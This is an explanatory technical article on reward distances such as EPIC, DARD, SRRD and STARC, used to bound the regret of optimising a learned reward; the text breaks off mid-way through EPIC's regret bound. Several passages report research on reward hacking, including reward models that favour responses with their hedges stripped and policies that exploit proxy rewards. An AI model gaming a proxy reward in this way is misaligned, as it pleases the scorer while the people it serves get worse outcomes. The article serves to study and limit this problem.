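# Reward distances such as EPIC and STARC as the radius of a set of plausible true rewards

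## The problem: bounding the harm of a reward that is only roughly right

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot controller or a language model, to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that a reward function assigns to each action the agent may take in each situation. For most tasks that people care about, nobody knows how to write this function correctly, so developers fit one to data, often to human judgements of which of two behaviours is better. This learned reward approximates the true reward, the function by which people should judge the resulting behaviour. The true reward usually stays unknown.

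A reward distance measures how far apart two reward functions are. Two well-known examples are EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), from 2020, and the STARC family (Standardised Reward Comparison), from 2023. A developer cannot observe the true reward, but may have grounds to believe that it lies within some distance of the learned one. The reward functions within that distance form a ball centred on the learned reward, and any of them could be the true reward. If a bound on the harm of optimising the learned reward holds for every reward function in the ball, it also holds for the true reward.

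### Policies, returns and occupancy measures

The standard model of an agent's task is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, and a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of a policy, J(π), is the average total discounted reward it collects.

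Return is easier to handle once one separates what the agent does from what that is worth. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted frequency with which it visits each state and takes each action there:

η(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The return is then a dot product, the sum over all states and actions of occupancy times reward:

J(π) = Σ η(s, a) · R(s, a)

An agent that stays in one state and takes the same action for ever, with γ = 0.9, has an occupancy of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 on that state-action pair. If the reward for the pair is 2, the return is 10 × 2 = 20. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) builds on the geometry behind this formula. The occupancy measures of all policies form a solid with flat faces, and its corners correspond to deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state. A reward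 function gives a direction across the solid, and optimising it means moving as far as possible in that direction.

In a small example, the only prompt is a question about the dose of a drug, and there are three possible responses. Response A answers confidently, B gives the same answer but states how uncertain it is, and C declines to answer. Suppose the learned reward gives them 1, 0 and −1. The prompt is the only state, and the episode ends after one response. The occupancy measure is therefore the policy's three response probabilities, and the learned return is the probability of A minus the probability of C. A policy that gives A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each has a learned return of 0.25. The possible policies form a triangle with "always A", "always B" and "always C" at its corners.

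### Rewards learned from preferences

In language models, learned rewards come mainly from reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the basic recipe, as Lambert (2025) describes it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers train a model to follow instructions, fit a reward model to human preferences between responses, and then use reinforcement learning to raise the language model's score under that reward model. The method is now one part of a longer training process that also includes reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, but it remains the main tool for style and for preferences that are hard to quantify.

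The usual way to fit a reward to human comparisons assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers one response to another with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is the first response's reward minus the second's. If responses A, B and C have rewards of 1, 0 and −1, about 73% of comparisons should favour A over B, and about 88% should favour A over C. Rewards of 101, 100 and 99 would fit the same comparisons equally well, because the differences are the same.

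Lambert calls the resulting signal "at best a proxy objective". *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs made of a good response and a "hacked" one. On average, the models scored the good response higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. On one kind of attack, which strips the hedges from a response, one model picked the good response 21.4% of the time. The same error could occur in the dosage example, where A may outscore B only because A has dropped its caveats. These pairs target known weaknesses, so the error rates on ordinary text are probably lower. But optimisation pushes a model towards whatever scores well, which can include hacked responses like these.

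According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the gap between learned and true reward usually grows as optimisation gets stronger, and eventually quality drops while the score still rises. But an imperfect reward need not lead to this. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple counterexample, a learned reward equal to the true reward plus a constant, which gives every output the wrong score but ranks them all correctly. The harm depends on how the error relates to the behaviour that optimisation favours, which an error rate alone doesn't measure.

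### Regret, and a set of candidates

The measure of harm is regret, the true return that someone loses by choosing the wrong policy. Skalse (2025), in *STARC*, a plain-language account of that family of distances, explains the version that they use. Take two policies, π₁ and π₂, where π₂ has at least as high a learned return as π₁. A developer who trusts the learned reward would accept a move from π₁ to π₂. The normalised regret of that move is

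(J(π₁) − J(π₂)) / (max J − min J)

with every return computed under the true reward, and the maximum and minimum taken over all policies. A value of 1 means a fall from the best possible policy to the worst. In the dosage example, suppose the true rewards of A, B and C are 0, 1 and −1, so that the hedged answer is the best one. Moving from "always B" to "always A" raises the learned return from 0 to 1 and lowers the true return from 1 to 0. True returns range over 2, so the normalised regret is 0.5.

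Nobody can compute this number without the true reward. But we can compute it for each reward function in a plausible set, which contains the candidates for the true reward, and report the largest value. This idea is older than reward models for language. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2012) used a "feasible reward set" of all the reward functions that a user's stated bounds, answers to questions or observed behaviour had not yet ruled out. For each policy, they computed the maximum regret over that set, which is the most the policy could lose, under any reward in the set, compared with the best policy for that same reward. They then looked for the policy that minimized this maximum regret.

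The alternative to using the worst case is to assign each reward a probability and average over them. Regan and Boutilier chose the worst case because it gives a guarantee on the loss and because they found that it is often easier to compute. The developer also doesn't have to justify a prior over reward functions, but must still justify the choice of set.

Their sets came from upper and lower limits on individual rewards. Later work builds the set around a learned or hand-written proxy reward. Karwowski and colleagues include every reward whose direction lies within a given angle of the proxy's. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, include every reward that has a given correlation with the proxy on the behaviour of a reference policy. They then train the agent to do well under the worst-case reward in that set.

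### Why a small error can always do some harm

One might hope that a small enough ball would rule out harm altogether. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, showed that it cannot, except in degenerate cases. They call two reward functions R₁ and R₂ hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

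In words, a pair of rewards is hackable if some change of policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. Their introductory example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the robot's reward covers only the attic, the pair is hackable because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms under the robot's reward, but lower under the owner's. If the robot's reward covers the attic and the bedroom, the pair is not hackable because no switch among the eight possible choices of rooms raises one return and lowers the other.

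A pair of rewards is unhackable if the two are equivalent, meaning that they put all policies in the same order, or if one of them is trivial, meaning that every policy earns the same return under it. Skalse and colleagues proved that these are the only unhackable pairs when the set of policies contains an open set. Roughly, this means that the set includes some policy and every policy reachable from it by small changes to its action probabilities. The set of all stochastic policies meets this condition. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the result again by a different route, stating that every pair of rewards that are neither trivial nor equivalent is hackable.

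The triangle of policies shows why. Return is linear in the probabilities, so the policies that share a given learned return lie on a straight line, and so do the policies that share a given true return. One line of each kind passes through any policy inside the triangle. If the two lines cross, they cut the surrounding area into four wedges, and in two of these one return rises while the other falls, so the pair is hackable. If the lines coincide, either both returns rise on the same side, which makes the rewards equivalent, or they rise on opposite sides, and every improvement in one lowers the other. In larger tasks, planes of higher dimension replace the lines, but the argument is much the same.

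Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still applies if we consider only policies whose return is within any fixed margin of the best, or only those that are almost deterministic. It fails for finite sets of policies, as the cleaning robot shows. Suppose a language model had only three possible policies, "always A", "always B" and "always C", and the true rewards were 1, 1 and −1. Learned rewards of 1, 0 and −1 would then never reverse a comparison. But they can if the model is allowed to mix responses. A policy that gives A 60% of the time and C 40% of the time has a higher learned return than "always B" (0.2 against 0) but a lower true return (0.2 against 1). Language models normally sample their responses, so mixtures are the realistic case.

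*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects the 2022 result on finite sets by adding the condition that the occupancy measures must not all lie on one line. If they do, a reward can only rank the policies one way, rank them the opposite way, or rank them all equal. This exception matters for very small examples, such as a prompt with two responses. If one response clearly outscores the other, a small enough error in the scores leaves the order of all policies unchanged and does no harm. With three responses, a small error is no longer guaranteed to preserve the order.

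So whenever policies can vary in at least two dimensions, a ball of any positive radius around a non-trivial learned reward contains rewards that form a hackable pair with it. But the loss can be small. Let the true rewards in the example be 1, 0.01 and −1. A policy that gives A 50.1% of the time and C 49.9% of the time has a learned return of 0.002, so it beats "always B" under the learned reward. Its true return is also 0.002, which is less than the 0.01 from "always B", so the pair is hackable. The true return of any policy equals its learned return plus 0.01 times the probability of B, so a change of policy that does not lower the learned return can lower the true return by at most 0.01, which is half a percent of the range of true returns. A yes-or-no test for hackability does not distinguish this error from a complete reversal of the reward, so a useful bound has to quantify how much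 true return can be lost.

Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", and suggest ignoring reversals in which the true returns differ by less than some ε. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* develops a similar relaxation for errors in an agent's model of its environment, and counts a reversal only if the returns differ by more than ε both under the model and in the real environment. Skalse and colleagues also stress that a hackable pair does not guarantee hacking, since training may never find the policies whose ranking is reversed. Simulations by Karwowski and colleagues support this. In their small environments, true reward rose and then fell as optimisation increased in 19.3% of experiments, which is common but far from universal.

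Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object instead that the 2022 standard is too restrictive, because almost no realistic proxy could meet it. They also point out that optimising −R lowers the true reward R, yet hardly anyone would call this reward hacking, since −R was never a reasonable stand-in for R. They count a case as hacking only if the two rewards are positively correlated on the behaviour of a reference policy and optimising the proxy leaves the true return below that policy's. This changes which rewards count as candidates and what counts as harm, but a numerical bound on the harm is still needed.

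### Why ordinary distance fails

A ball needs a distance, and the obvious choice is the Euclidean one: subtract the two rewards entry by entry, square the differences, add them up and take the root. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, reject it because it goes wrong in both directions. Any reward R and a positive multiple cR order all policies identically, yet the distance between them grows without limit as c grows. The rewards εR and −εR order policies in opposite ways (unless R is trivial), yet the distance between them shrinks to nothing as ε does. With R = (1, 0, −1), the learned reward of the example:

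| Pair of rewards | Euclidean distance | Order of policies |
|---|---|---|
| R and 100R | 140.0 | identical |
| 0.01R and −0.01R | 0.028 | opposite |

A Euclidean ball of radius 0.03 around 0.01R therefore contains a reward under which the learned optimum, "always A", is the worst policy, with a normalised regret of 1, the maximum. The same ball excludes 100R, which would have been harmless because "always A" is also optimal under it.

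EPIC and STARC both avoid this fault by bringing the two rewards to a common scale before comparing them. But rewards can also differ harmlessly in other ways. Adding 100 to all three rewards in the example moves the reward by a Euclidean distance of 173 but doesn't change how any two policies compare. A subtler example, in tasks with many steps, is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward and also leaves the order of policies unchanged.

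Capping the error in each state separately doesn't help much either. Some work on robust decision processes assumes that the learned and true rewards differ by at most a constant c in every state, but Laidlaw and colleagues found that in many realistic cases of reward hacking the two can differ by arbitrarily large amounts in certain states.

A suitable distance must therefore be zero between some reward functions that differ, which an ordinary metric does not allow. Mathematicians call such a distance a pseudometric. Like a metric, it is never negative, it is the same in both directions, and the distance between two rewards is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third.

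### The procedure

Put together, bounding the harm of a learned reward takes these steps:

1. Choose a distance that ignores harmless differences between rewards and picks up harmful ones.
2. Find a theorem that turns the distance into a bound on normalised regret.
3. Measure the radius, the largest distance from the learned reward at which a reward still counts as plausible.
4. Compute the worst case over the ball, for a given policy or for the policy that does best against it.
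5. Apply the result to the model at hand, and ask whether the ball was a defensible plausible set in the first place.

These bounds are all worst-case. They hold even for the least favourable reward in the ball, however unlikely that reward is, so the actual loss may be far smaller, and they don't give the probability of any outcome. They also depend entirely on the radius. Karwowski and colleagues warn of this dependence in their own method, which stops training early based on an assumed angle between the proxy and true rewards. If the real angle is larger, the policy may in the worst case do as badly as one trained without any precaution.

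## Choosing the distance: which differences between rewards to ignore

Every reward distance ignores some differences between rewards, on the assumption that they are harmless. If it counts a harmless difference, the ball has to be larger than necessary to contain the true reward, and the bound on regret gets looser. If it ignores a harmful one, two rewards at distance zero can rank policies differently, and no bound on regret can hold.

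Suppose a robot is in either a hall or a kitchen and chooses at every step to stay or to move. Staying always works, but the floor is slippery, so a move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. The robot starts in the hall, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. It earns 1 for every step that ends in the kitchen and 0 for every other step. This "kitchen reward" depends on the next state s′, so it has the form R(s, a, s′).

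### Three harmless changes

Positive scaling multiplies every reward, and therefore every return, by the same positive number.

Potential shaping gives each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each step. Suppose the hall has a potential of 1 and the kitchen a potential of 0:

| Step | Kitchen reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| hall to hall | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
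| hall to kitchen | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| kitchen to hall | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| kitchen to kitchen | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The shaped reward lowers every policy's return by exactly 1, the potential of the starting state, although it looks wrong because it gives 0 for entering the kitchen and 0.9 for leaving it. Going to the kitchen and staying there now returns 8.76 instead of 9.76, and staying in the hall returns −1 instead of 0. Each step adds a potential for its next state, and the following step subtracts it again, so only −Φ(s₀) remains in the sum. Adding a constant c to every reward is a special case in which every state has the potential c/(γ − 1).

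S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average for each state and action. Under the kitchen reward, a move from the hall earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if the robot slips, which averages 0.8. Suppose a "slip reward" gives 0.5 for success and 2 for slipping, and otherwise equals the kitchen reward. Its average for the move is also 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8. The robot can't choose whether it slips, so every policy has the same return under both rewards. Rewards for steps that never happen, such as a "stay" that ends in the other room, can take any value.

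*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Skalse and Abate, proves that this list is complete. In a fixed environment, two rewards put all policies in the same order if and only if some combination of scaling, shaping and S′-redistribution turns one into the other. The "if" part follows from the examples. The proof of the "only if" part first shows that if two rewards order all policies the same way, their returns satisfy J₁ = aJ₂ + b, where a > 0. After R₂ is multiplied by a, the returns differ only by b. Shaping the scaled reward with a potential of −b on the starting states and 0 elsewhere adds b to every return. The two rewards now give every policy the same return, and a lemma shows that any remaining difference must be S′-redistribution or shaping whose potential averages zero over the starting states.

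Shaping and S′-redistribution can be safely ignored only in a fixed environment. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) explains that shaping depends on the discount factor and S′-redistribution on the transition probabilities. If the floor became so slippery that only one move in ten succeeded, the best policy under the slip reward would be to leave the kitchen and go back to slipping in the hall, while the kitchen reward would still favour staying in the kitchen. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that, for the same reason, a reward learning method that assumes the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities loses the guarantee that its learned reward has the same optimal policies as the true one.

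Another good reason to remove shaping before drawing the ball is that part of the radius otherwise measures differences that cannot do any harm. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that if a plausible set extends even slightly in every direction around the learned reward, it contains shaped copies of that reward. The proof takes any non-constant potential and scales down the shaping term until the shaped reward fits inside the set.

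A distance can also compare the returns of whole episodes instead of single rewards, but it ignores shaping only if the episodes start alike, because shaping lowers an episode's return by the potential of its first state. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes an alignment measure based on preferences between sets of trajectories, and proves that shaping doesn't change the measure when the sets share a starting distribution. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020), which introduced EPIC, tested the correlation between episode returns as an alternative. In a task with random starting positions, this alternative put two equivalent rewards 0.56 apart on a scale from 0 to 1.

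### EPIC: remove shaping without knowing the environment

EPIC first canonicalises each reward, which means that it maps all rewards that differ only by shaping to a single representative. It needs a distribution over states and a distribution over actions, from which it draws states S and S′ and an action A, all independently. The canonical reward is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

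The expectation uses the average reward for leaving a state as a stand-in for its potential. Raising Φ(s) lowers both R(s, a, s′) and the average reward for leaving s by the same amount, so subtracting that average cancels the change. The term for s′ works the same way, and the last term removes any constant.

In the robot example, with both states and both actions equally likely, the average kitchen reward for leaving either room is 0.5. The formula gives −0.5 for steps that end in the hall and 0.5 for steps that end in the kitchen. Under the shaped reward, the averages are −0.05 for leaving the hall and 0.95 for leaving the kitchen, but the formula gives the same values as before.

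EPIC then compares the two canonical rewards over transitions from a coverage distribution, using the Pearson distance

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

where ρ is the correlation between them. The distance is 0 for a correlation of 1, about 0.71 for a correlation of 0, and 1 for a correlation of −1. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so this step removes positive scaling. Without canonicalisation, the kitchen reward and its shaped version have a correlation of only 0.10 and a Pearson distance of 0.67. Their EPIC distance is 0.

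Gleave and colleagues deliberately left the transition probabilities out of the formula, because an agent may meet different dynamics after deployment. In one of their examples, two rewards on a small grid, "Path" and "Cliff", share an optimal policy as long as every move succeeds. If the agent can slip, the best policy under Cliff takes a detour with a penalty of 1 to stay away from squares with a penalty of 4. Training a policy on the grid without slipping would suggest that the two rewards are equivalent, but the EPIC distance between them is 0.27.

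The drawback is that EPIC does not remove S′-redistribution. In the robot example, with all eight combinations of state, action and next state equally likely, the kitchen reward and the slip reward are 0.70 apart, almost as far as two unrelated rewards. They are equivalent on this particular floor, but the large distance is appropriate if the floor may change, because they could then stop being equivalent.

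But EPIC can also separate rewards that are equivalent under any dynamics. In the STARC paper, Skalse and colleagues give two rewards that are zero except for one action in one state. The first reward is 1 if that action leaves the agent where it was and a small positive ε if it leads to a certain other state. The second swaps these values. If those are the only two states, both rewards give that action a positive expected reward, however likely each outcome is, and give every other action zero. They therefore always order policies the same way, yet the EPIC distance between them is positive.

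### DARD and SRRD: use only transitions that occur

EPIC draws S and S′ independently, so it also evaluates rewards on steps that cannot happen, such as a household robot teleporting across a room. A hand-written reward may have sensible values for these steps, but a learned reward was not trained on them, so its output is close to arbitrary.

Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, proposed DARD, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, as a remedy. It needs a model of the environment. From this model it draws S′ as a successor of s, and S″ as a successor of s′:

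C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

The second step is again the Pearson distance. To compare DARD with EPIC, Wulfe and colleagues built a reward that equals a shaped version of the true one on feasible steps and is random noise on all others. In a navigation task with bouncing balls, its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.64, and its DARD distance was 0. A reward model they fitted by regression led to policies at least as good as those from the true reward, but its EPIC distance was 0.69 and its DARD distance was 0.03. When they trained the same kind of model on shuffled, mostly impossible steps, its EPIC distance fell to 0.01, which supports their diagnosis.

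DARD works badly where all the steps available from a state have nearly the same reward, for example in robot control with very short time steps. The transformation then subtracts almost everything except noise. Wulfe and colleagues report this themselves. Skalse and colleagues make more basic criticisms:

- The term R(S′, A, S″) depends on s and s′ together, which a shaping term cannot do. So DARD's transformation does more than shape the reward, and it is unclear whether the result even orders policies as the original did.
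- Applying the transformation twice can give a different result from applying it once.
- Nobody has proved a regret bound for DARD, so pairs with a small distance and a large regret might exist.
- Impossible steps still affect it, because S″ is a successor of s′ and need not be reachable from S′.

For the last point, they construct three states that follow one another in a circle whatever the agent does. Two rewards are zero on every possible step and differ only on impossible ones, so all policies are equally good under both, but the DARD distance between them is positive. The example depends on measuring the distance over pairs of independently drawn states, and the definition by Wulfe and colleagues also allows a distribution that covers only possible steps. Even then, the mismatch between S′ and S″ can introduce impossible steps in less regular environments.

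Data can also be missing for steps that are possible. On a 10 × 10 grid there are at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them, and a log of its behaviour may contain fewer still. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, measured how this affects EPIC's canonical reward. They took a constant reward in an eight-state example and shaped it with 1,000 random potentials. When the sample included every transition, the canonical value of a given step was the same for every potential. With about a third of the transitions missing, its standard deviation was 2.84, and with about 77% missing it was 7.36.

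Their alternative is SRRD, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance. It draws S₁ from the successors of s′, and S₂ from the successors of s, leaving out terminal states. S₃ ranges over all starting points of transitions in the sample, S₄ over their successors, S₅ over the successors of S₁ and S₆ over those of S₂:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)]

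The reasoning starts as in EPIC, except that each state gets its own set of successors. This leaves the potentials of S₁ to S₄, which the four extra terms cancel. Those terms also introduce potentials of S₅ and S₆, but these cancel because each appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The Pearson distance follows as before.

Nyanhongo and colleagues prove upper limits on the shaping that remains when transitions are missing. If M is the largest potential and Z the largest unshaped reward, the relative error is at most M/(3Z) for SRRD, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/Z for EPIC. The relative error is the remaining shaping divided by Z times the number of terms in the formula, which is eight for SRRD and four for DARD. Both limits therefore allow up to 8M/3 of remaining shaping. By this theorem, SRRD has a better limit than EPIC, but its limit is lower than DARD's only because its divisor is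 larger.

The experiments are better evidence. On 20 × 20 grids, with 200 simulations per setting, the SRRD distance between a reward and its shaped copy approached zero with fewer sampled transitions than EPIC or DARD needed. Nyanhongo and colleagues also used the distances to guess which agent had produced a given reward, in seven domains that included StarCraft II and hospital records. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 comparisons and than DARD in 24. In StarCraft II, with the game's own score as the reward, SRRD identified the correct agent 76.5% of the time, against 67.4% for EPIC and 69.5% for DARD. Telling agents apart is a different task from predicting regret, and the study did not test STARC.

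### STARC: remove everything harmless in a known environment

DARD and SRRD change how one estimates the shaping, but neither removes S′-redistribution. STARC does, and every distance in the family has the same three steps:

1. Canonicalise with a linear map c, which changes a reward only by shaping and S′-redistribution, and gives two rewards the same result exactly when they differ only in those ways.
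2. Normalise by dividing c(R) by its size, measured with some norm n. If c(R) is zero, leave it at zero.
3. Measure the distance between the two results with a metric m, which can be any norm or anything that stays within constant factors of one.

The theorem on the three changes implies that the resulting distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. STARC distances also give upper and lower bounds on normalised regret.

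The practical choice for c is value-adjusted levelling. It fixes some policy π and uses its value function V, where V(s) is the return that π would collect from state s onwards:

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

Here S′ is sampled from the real transition probabilities. Averaging over S′ removes redistribution, and the value function acts as a potential that cancels any shaping. The result is the gain from taking action a once and then following π, instead of following π from the start.

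Let π be the policy that always stays. Under the kitchen reward, the hall is worth 0 and the kitchen 10. A move from the hall earns 0.8 on average and leads to a state worth 8 on average, or 7.2 after discounting, so its canonical value is 0.8 + 7.2 − 0 = 8. The canonical value of a move from the kitchen is 0.2 + 1.8 − 10 = −8, and that of staying is 0 in both rooms. The shaped reward makes the hall worth −1 instead of 0, but it gives the same four canonical values, and so does the slip reward. The STARC distance between any two of these rewards is therefore zero on this floor.

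Value-adjusted levelling needs samples from the environment, but no explicit model of it. Nyanhongo and colleagues object that computing a value function can take about as much computation as training a policy, and reward distances are meant to avoid training one. The objection is partly valid in large environments, where estimating V requires training a neural network. But π stays fixed and can be any policy, so the user can choose one whose values are easy to estimate.

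Another canonicalisation makes the result as small as possible under a given norm. For Euclidean norms, weighted or not, it exists and is unique, and it gives tighter regret bounds. Skalse and colleagues left it out of their experiments because it required too much computation.

### Rewards as directions

A reward function is a list of numbers, so one can picture it as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each combination of state, action and next state. Shaping and S′-redistribution move the tip of the arrow in certain directions, and canonicalisation removes those directions. This leaves |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. In the robot example, eight dimensions shrink to two, one for the advantage of moving over staying in each room. Normalising then makes all the arrows equally long, so rewards differ only in direction. With a Euclidean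 norm, the tips lie on a sphere, which is a circle in the robot example. A trivial reward has no direction after canonicalisation, so it stays at the centre.

The solid of occupancy measures has the same number of dimensions. Return is the dot product of occupancy and reward, so the part of a reward perpendicular to this solid adds the same amount to every policy's return. The order of policies depends only on the direction of the part that lies along the solid. When these directions are close for two rewards, few changes of policy raise return under one reward and lower it under the other. Every STARC distance between non-trivial rewards is within constant factors of the angle between these directions.

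This picture links the distances to each other. Let X and Y be two canonical rewards on a random transition, both centred so that their average is zero. Their correlation is

ρ = E[XY] / (√E[X²] · √E[Y²])

This is a dot product divided by two lengths, if each transition counts in proportion to its probability. It is therefore the cosine of the angle θ between the two rewards. Since 1 − cos θ = 2 sin²(θ/2), the Pearson distance is

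D = √((1 − cos θ)/2) = sin(θ/2)

On the unit sphere, the straight line between the two tips has length 2 sin(θ/2), so D is half that length. Equivalently, ρ = 1 − 2D².

| Pearson distance | Angle | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.5° | 0.98 |
| 0.3 | 34.9° | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 0.5 |
| 0.55 | 66.7° | about 0.4 |

In the earlier example of a question about a drug dose, the learned reward (1, 0, −1) and the true reward (0, 1, −1) are both centred when the three responses are weighted equally. Their dot product is 1 and both have length √2, so the correlation is 0.5, the angle is 60° and the distance is 0.5. Even a distance of 0.3 requires a correlation of 0.82.

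The conversion holds only if the rewards are centred and the same weights define the correlation and the angle. The weights must match because a correlation over one set of transitions doesn't determine an angle over another. Skalse and colleagues point out that for EPIC, meeting these conditions means using the same distribution to canonicalise rewards and to compute the Pearson distance, which Gleave and colleagues did not require.

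The same distance can also mean different things under different members of the STARC family. Suppose an "effort reward" equals the kitchen reward but subtracts 0.5 for every attempted move. With value-adjusted levelling based on a policy π that always stays, the canonical values for moving change from 8 and −8 to 7.5 and −8.5. The angle between the two rewards is 3.6°, and the STARC distance, which is half the distance between the normalised arrows, is 0.03. If π instead chooses at random between staying and moving, the angle is 27° and the STARC distance is 0.23. Both versions are legitimate and differ only by a bounded factor, but here that factor is more than seven. A reported radius therefore needs to specify the exact distance function used.

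### How well the distances track regret

The usual way to check a reward model is to train a policy on it. In their survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) list distances as an alternative for datasets with known true rewards. They also warn that the link between a reward model and the final policy is too loose for any single test to be enough. Several studies have measured how loose this link is for these distances.

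Gleave and colleagues learned rewards for a maze in four ways and trained policies on them. Two rewards, one fitted to reward labels and the other to preferences, had EPIC distances of 0.04 and 0.07 from the true reward, measured on the transitions of a random policy. Policies trained on them had average returns of −5.5 and −5.6, close to the −5.2 from training on the true reward. The other two rewards, inferred from demonstrations, had distances of 0.57 and 0.78 and led to returns of −27 and −31. The same two groups appeared in a second maze with the wall moved. This is encouraging, but four rewards in two clear groups aren't enough to establish how precisely EPIC distance predicts return.

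Wulfe and colleagues found a case where EPIC ranked two learned rewards in the wrong order. On a simulated robot arm, a reward learned from preferences had a slightly smaller EPIC distance than one learned by regression (0.165 against 0.182), yet its policies earned a return of 33, compared with 82 for the regression reward's policies. DARD ranked the two correctly, with distances of 0.064 and 0.050, but the small gap between them gave little indication of how much worse the first reward's policies would be.

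The largest comparison is by Skalse and colleagues. They generated random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, and 49,152 pairs of rewards, many of them close together. Then they computed 223 pseudometrics, made by combining different canonicalisations, normalisations and metrics, and correlated each with regret. The table shows the results for the Euclidean norm in both steps, which is the original form of EPIC and DARD, and for the best choice of norms in each case:

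| Canonicalisation | Euclidean norms | Best norms |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.618 | 0.633 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.830 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.861 |
| value-adjusted, removing shaping only | 0.782 | 0.876 |
| value-adjusted levelling (STARC) | 0.856 | 0.873 |

With Euclidean norms, STARC is clearly ahead. With the best norms, its lead over EPIC narrows, and a version that removes only shaping does as well as STARC. The norm in this shaping-only version weights each transition according to its probability, so impossible transitions drop out, and Skalse and colleagues suggest that this partly removes S′-redistribution. The advantage of full canonicalisation is mostly reliability. The worst normalised STARC version had a correlation of 0.707, whereas EPIC fell to 0.052 with one combination of norms. Normalisation matters even more, since without it value-adjusted levelling with a Euclidean metric had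 a correlation of 0.146.

These figures come from a test in which regret compares only optimal policies and is averaged over both directions, but a bound has to cover any policy change that increases the learned reward. The dynamics were also known and fixed, which suits STARC and leaves EPIC's robustness to changes in dynamics untested.

A correlation also doesn't measure whether the distances have the right size, which matters for a radius. Skalse and colleagues estimated STARC distances, which range from 0 to 2, by sampling in a continuous robot-arm task. The estimate was 0.90 for a shaped copy of the true reward, whose exact distance is 0, and 1.71 for the negated reward, whose exact distance is 2. The estimates put the rewards in the right order, which may be enough for choosing between reward models. But a developer who used 0.90 as a radius would draw a very large ball around a reward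 with no harmful error.

### Which distance to use

STARC is the best choice if the environment is fixed and one can at least sample from it. It ignores exactly the differences that cannot change the order of policies, and it predicted regret most reliably in the large comparison. If the learned reward will be used in several known environments, one can compute a STARC distance for each, using that environment's transition probabilities.

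EPIC makes more sense when the dynamics are unknown or likely to change after deployment. Differences that are harmless redistribution under the current dynamics may change the best policy under new ones, as with the robot on the slippery floor. But the reward must then give meaningful values on transitions that do not currently occur, which is doubtful for most learned rewards.

DARD avoids most of those transitions and is useful for ranking learned rewards when the physics will stay the same. SRRD suits a fixed log of behaviour with many gaps, where estimating a value function would be impractical. Both can help to compare reward models, but DARD lacks the regret bound that a ball needs to support a guarantee. Nyanhongo and colleagues prove a regret bound for SRRD, but SRRD, like EPIC, still counts S′-redistribution as a real difference.

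## From a distance to a bound on regret

A radius limits regret if a theorem shows that regret is at most some constant times the distance. If the constant is 2, a radius of 0.05 limits regret to 10% of the range of returns, but if the constant is 2,000, the same radius doesn't rule out any amount of regret. Both EPIC and STARC have such theorems, but the constants can be very large, and EPIC's theorem doesn't express regret as a fraction of the range of returns.

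### EPIC's bound

Let R₁ be the true reward and R₂ the learned one, let J₁ and J₂ be the returns under each, and let π₁* and π₂* be policies that are optimal for each. For tasks with finitely many states and actions, Gleave and colleagues proved that

J₁(π₁*) − J₁(π₂*) ≤ 16 · K · ‖R₁‖ · D / (1 − γ)

The left side is the true return that a developer loses by optimising the learned reward instead of the true one. On the right side:

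- D is the EPIC distance between the two rewards.
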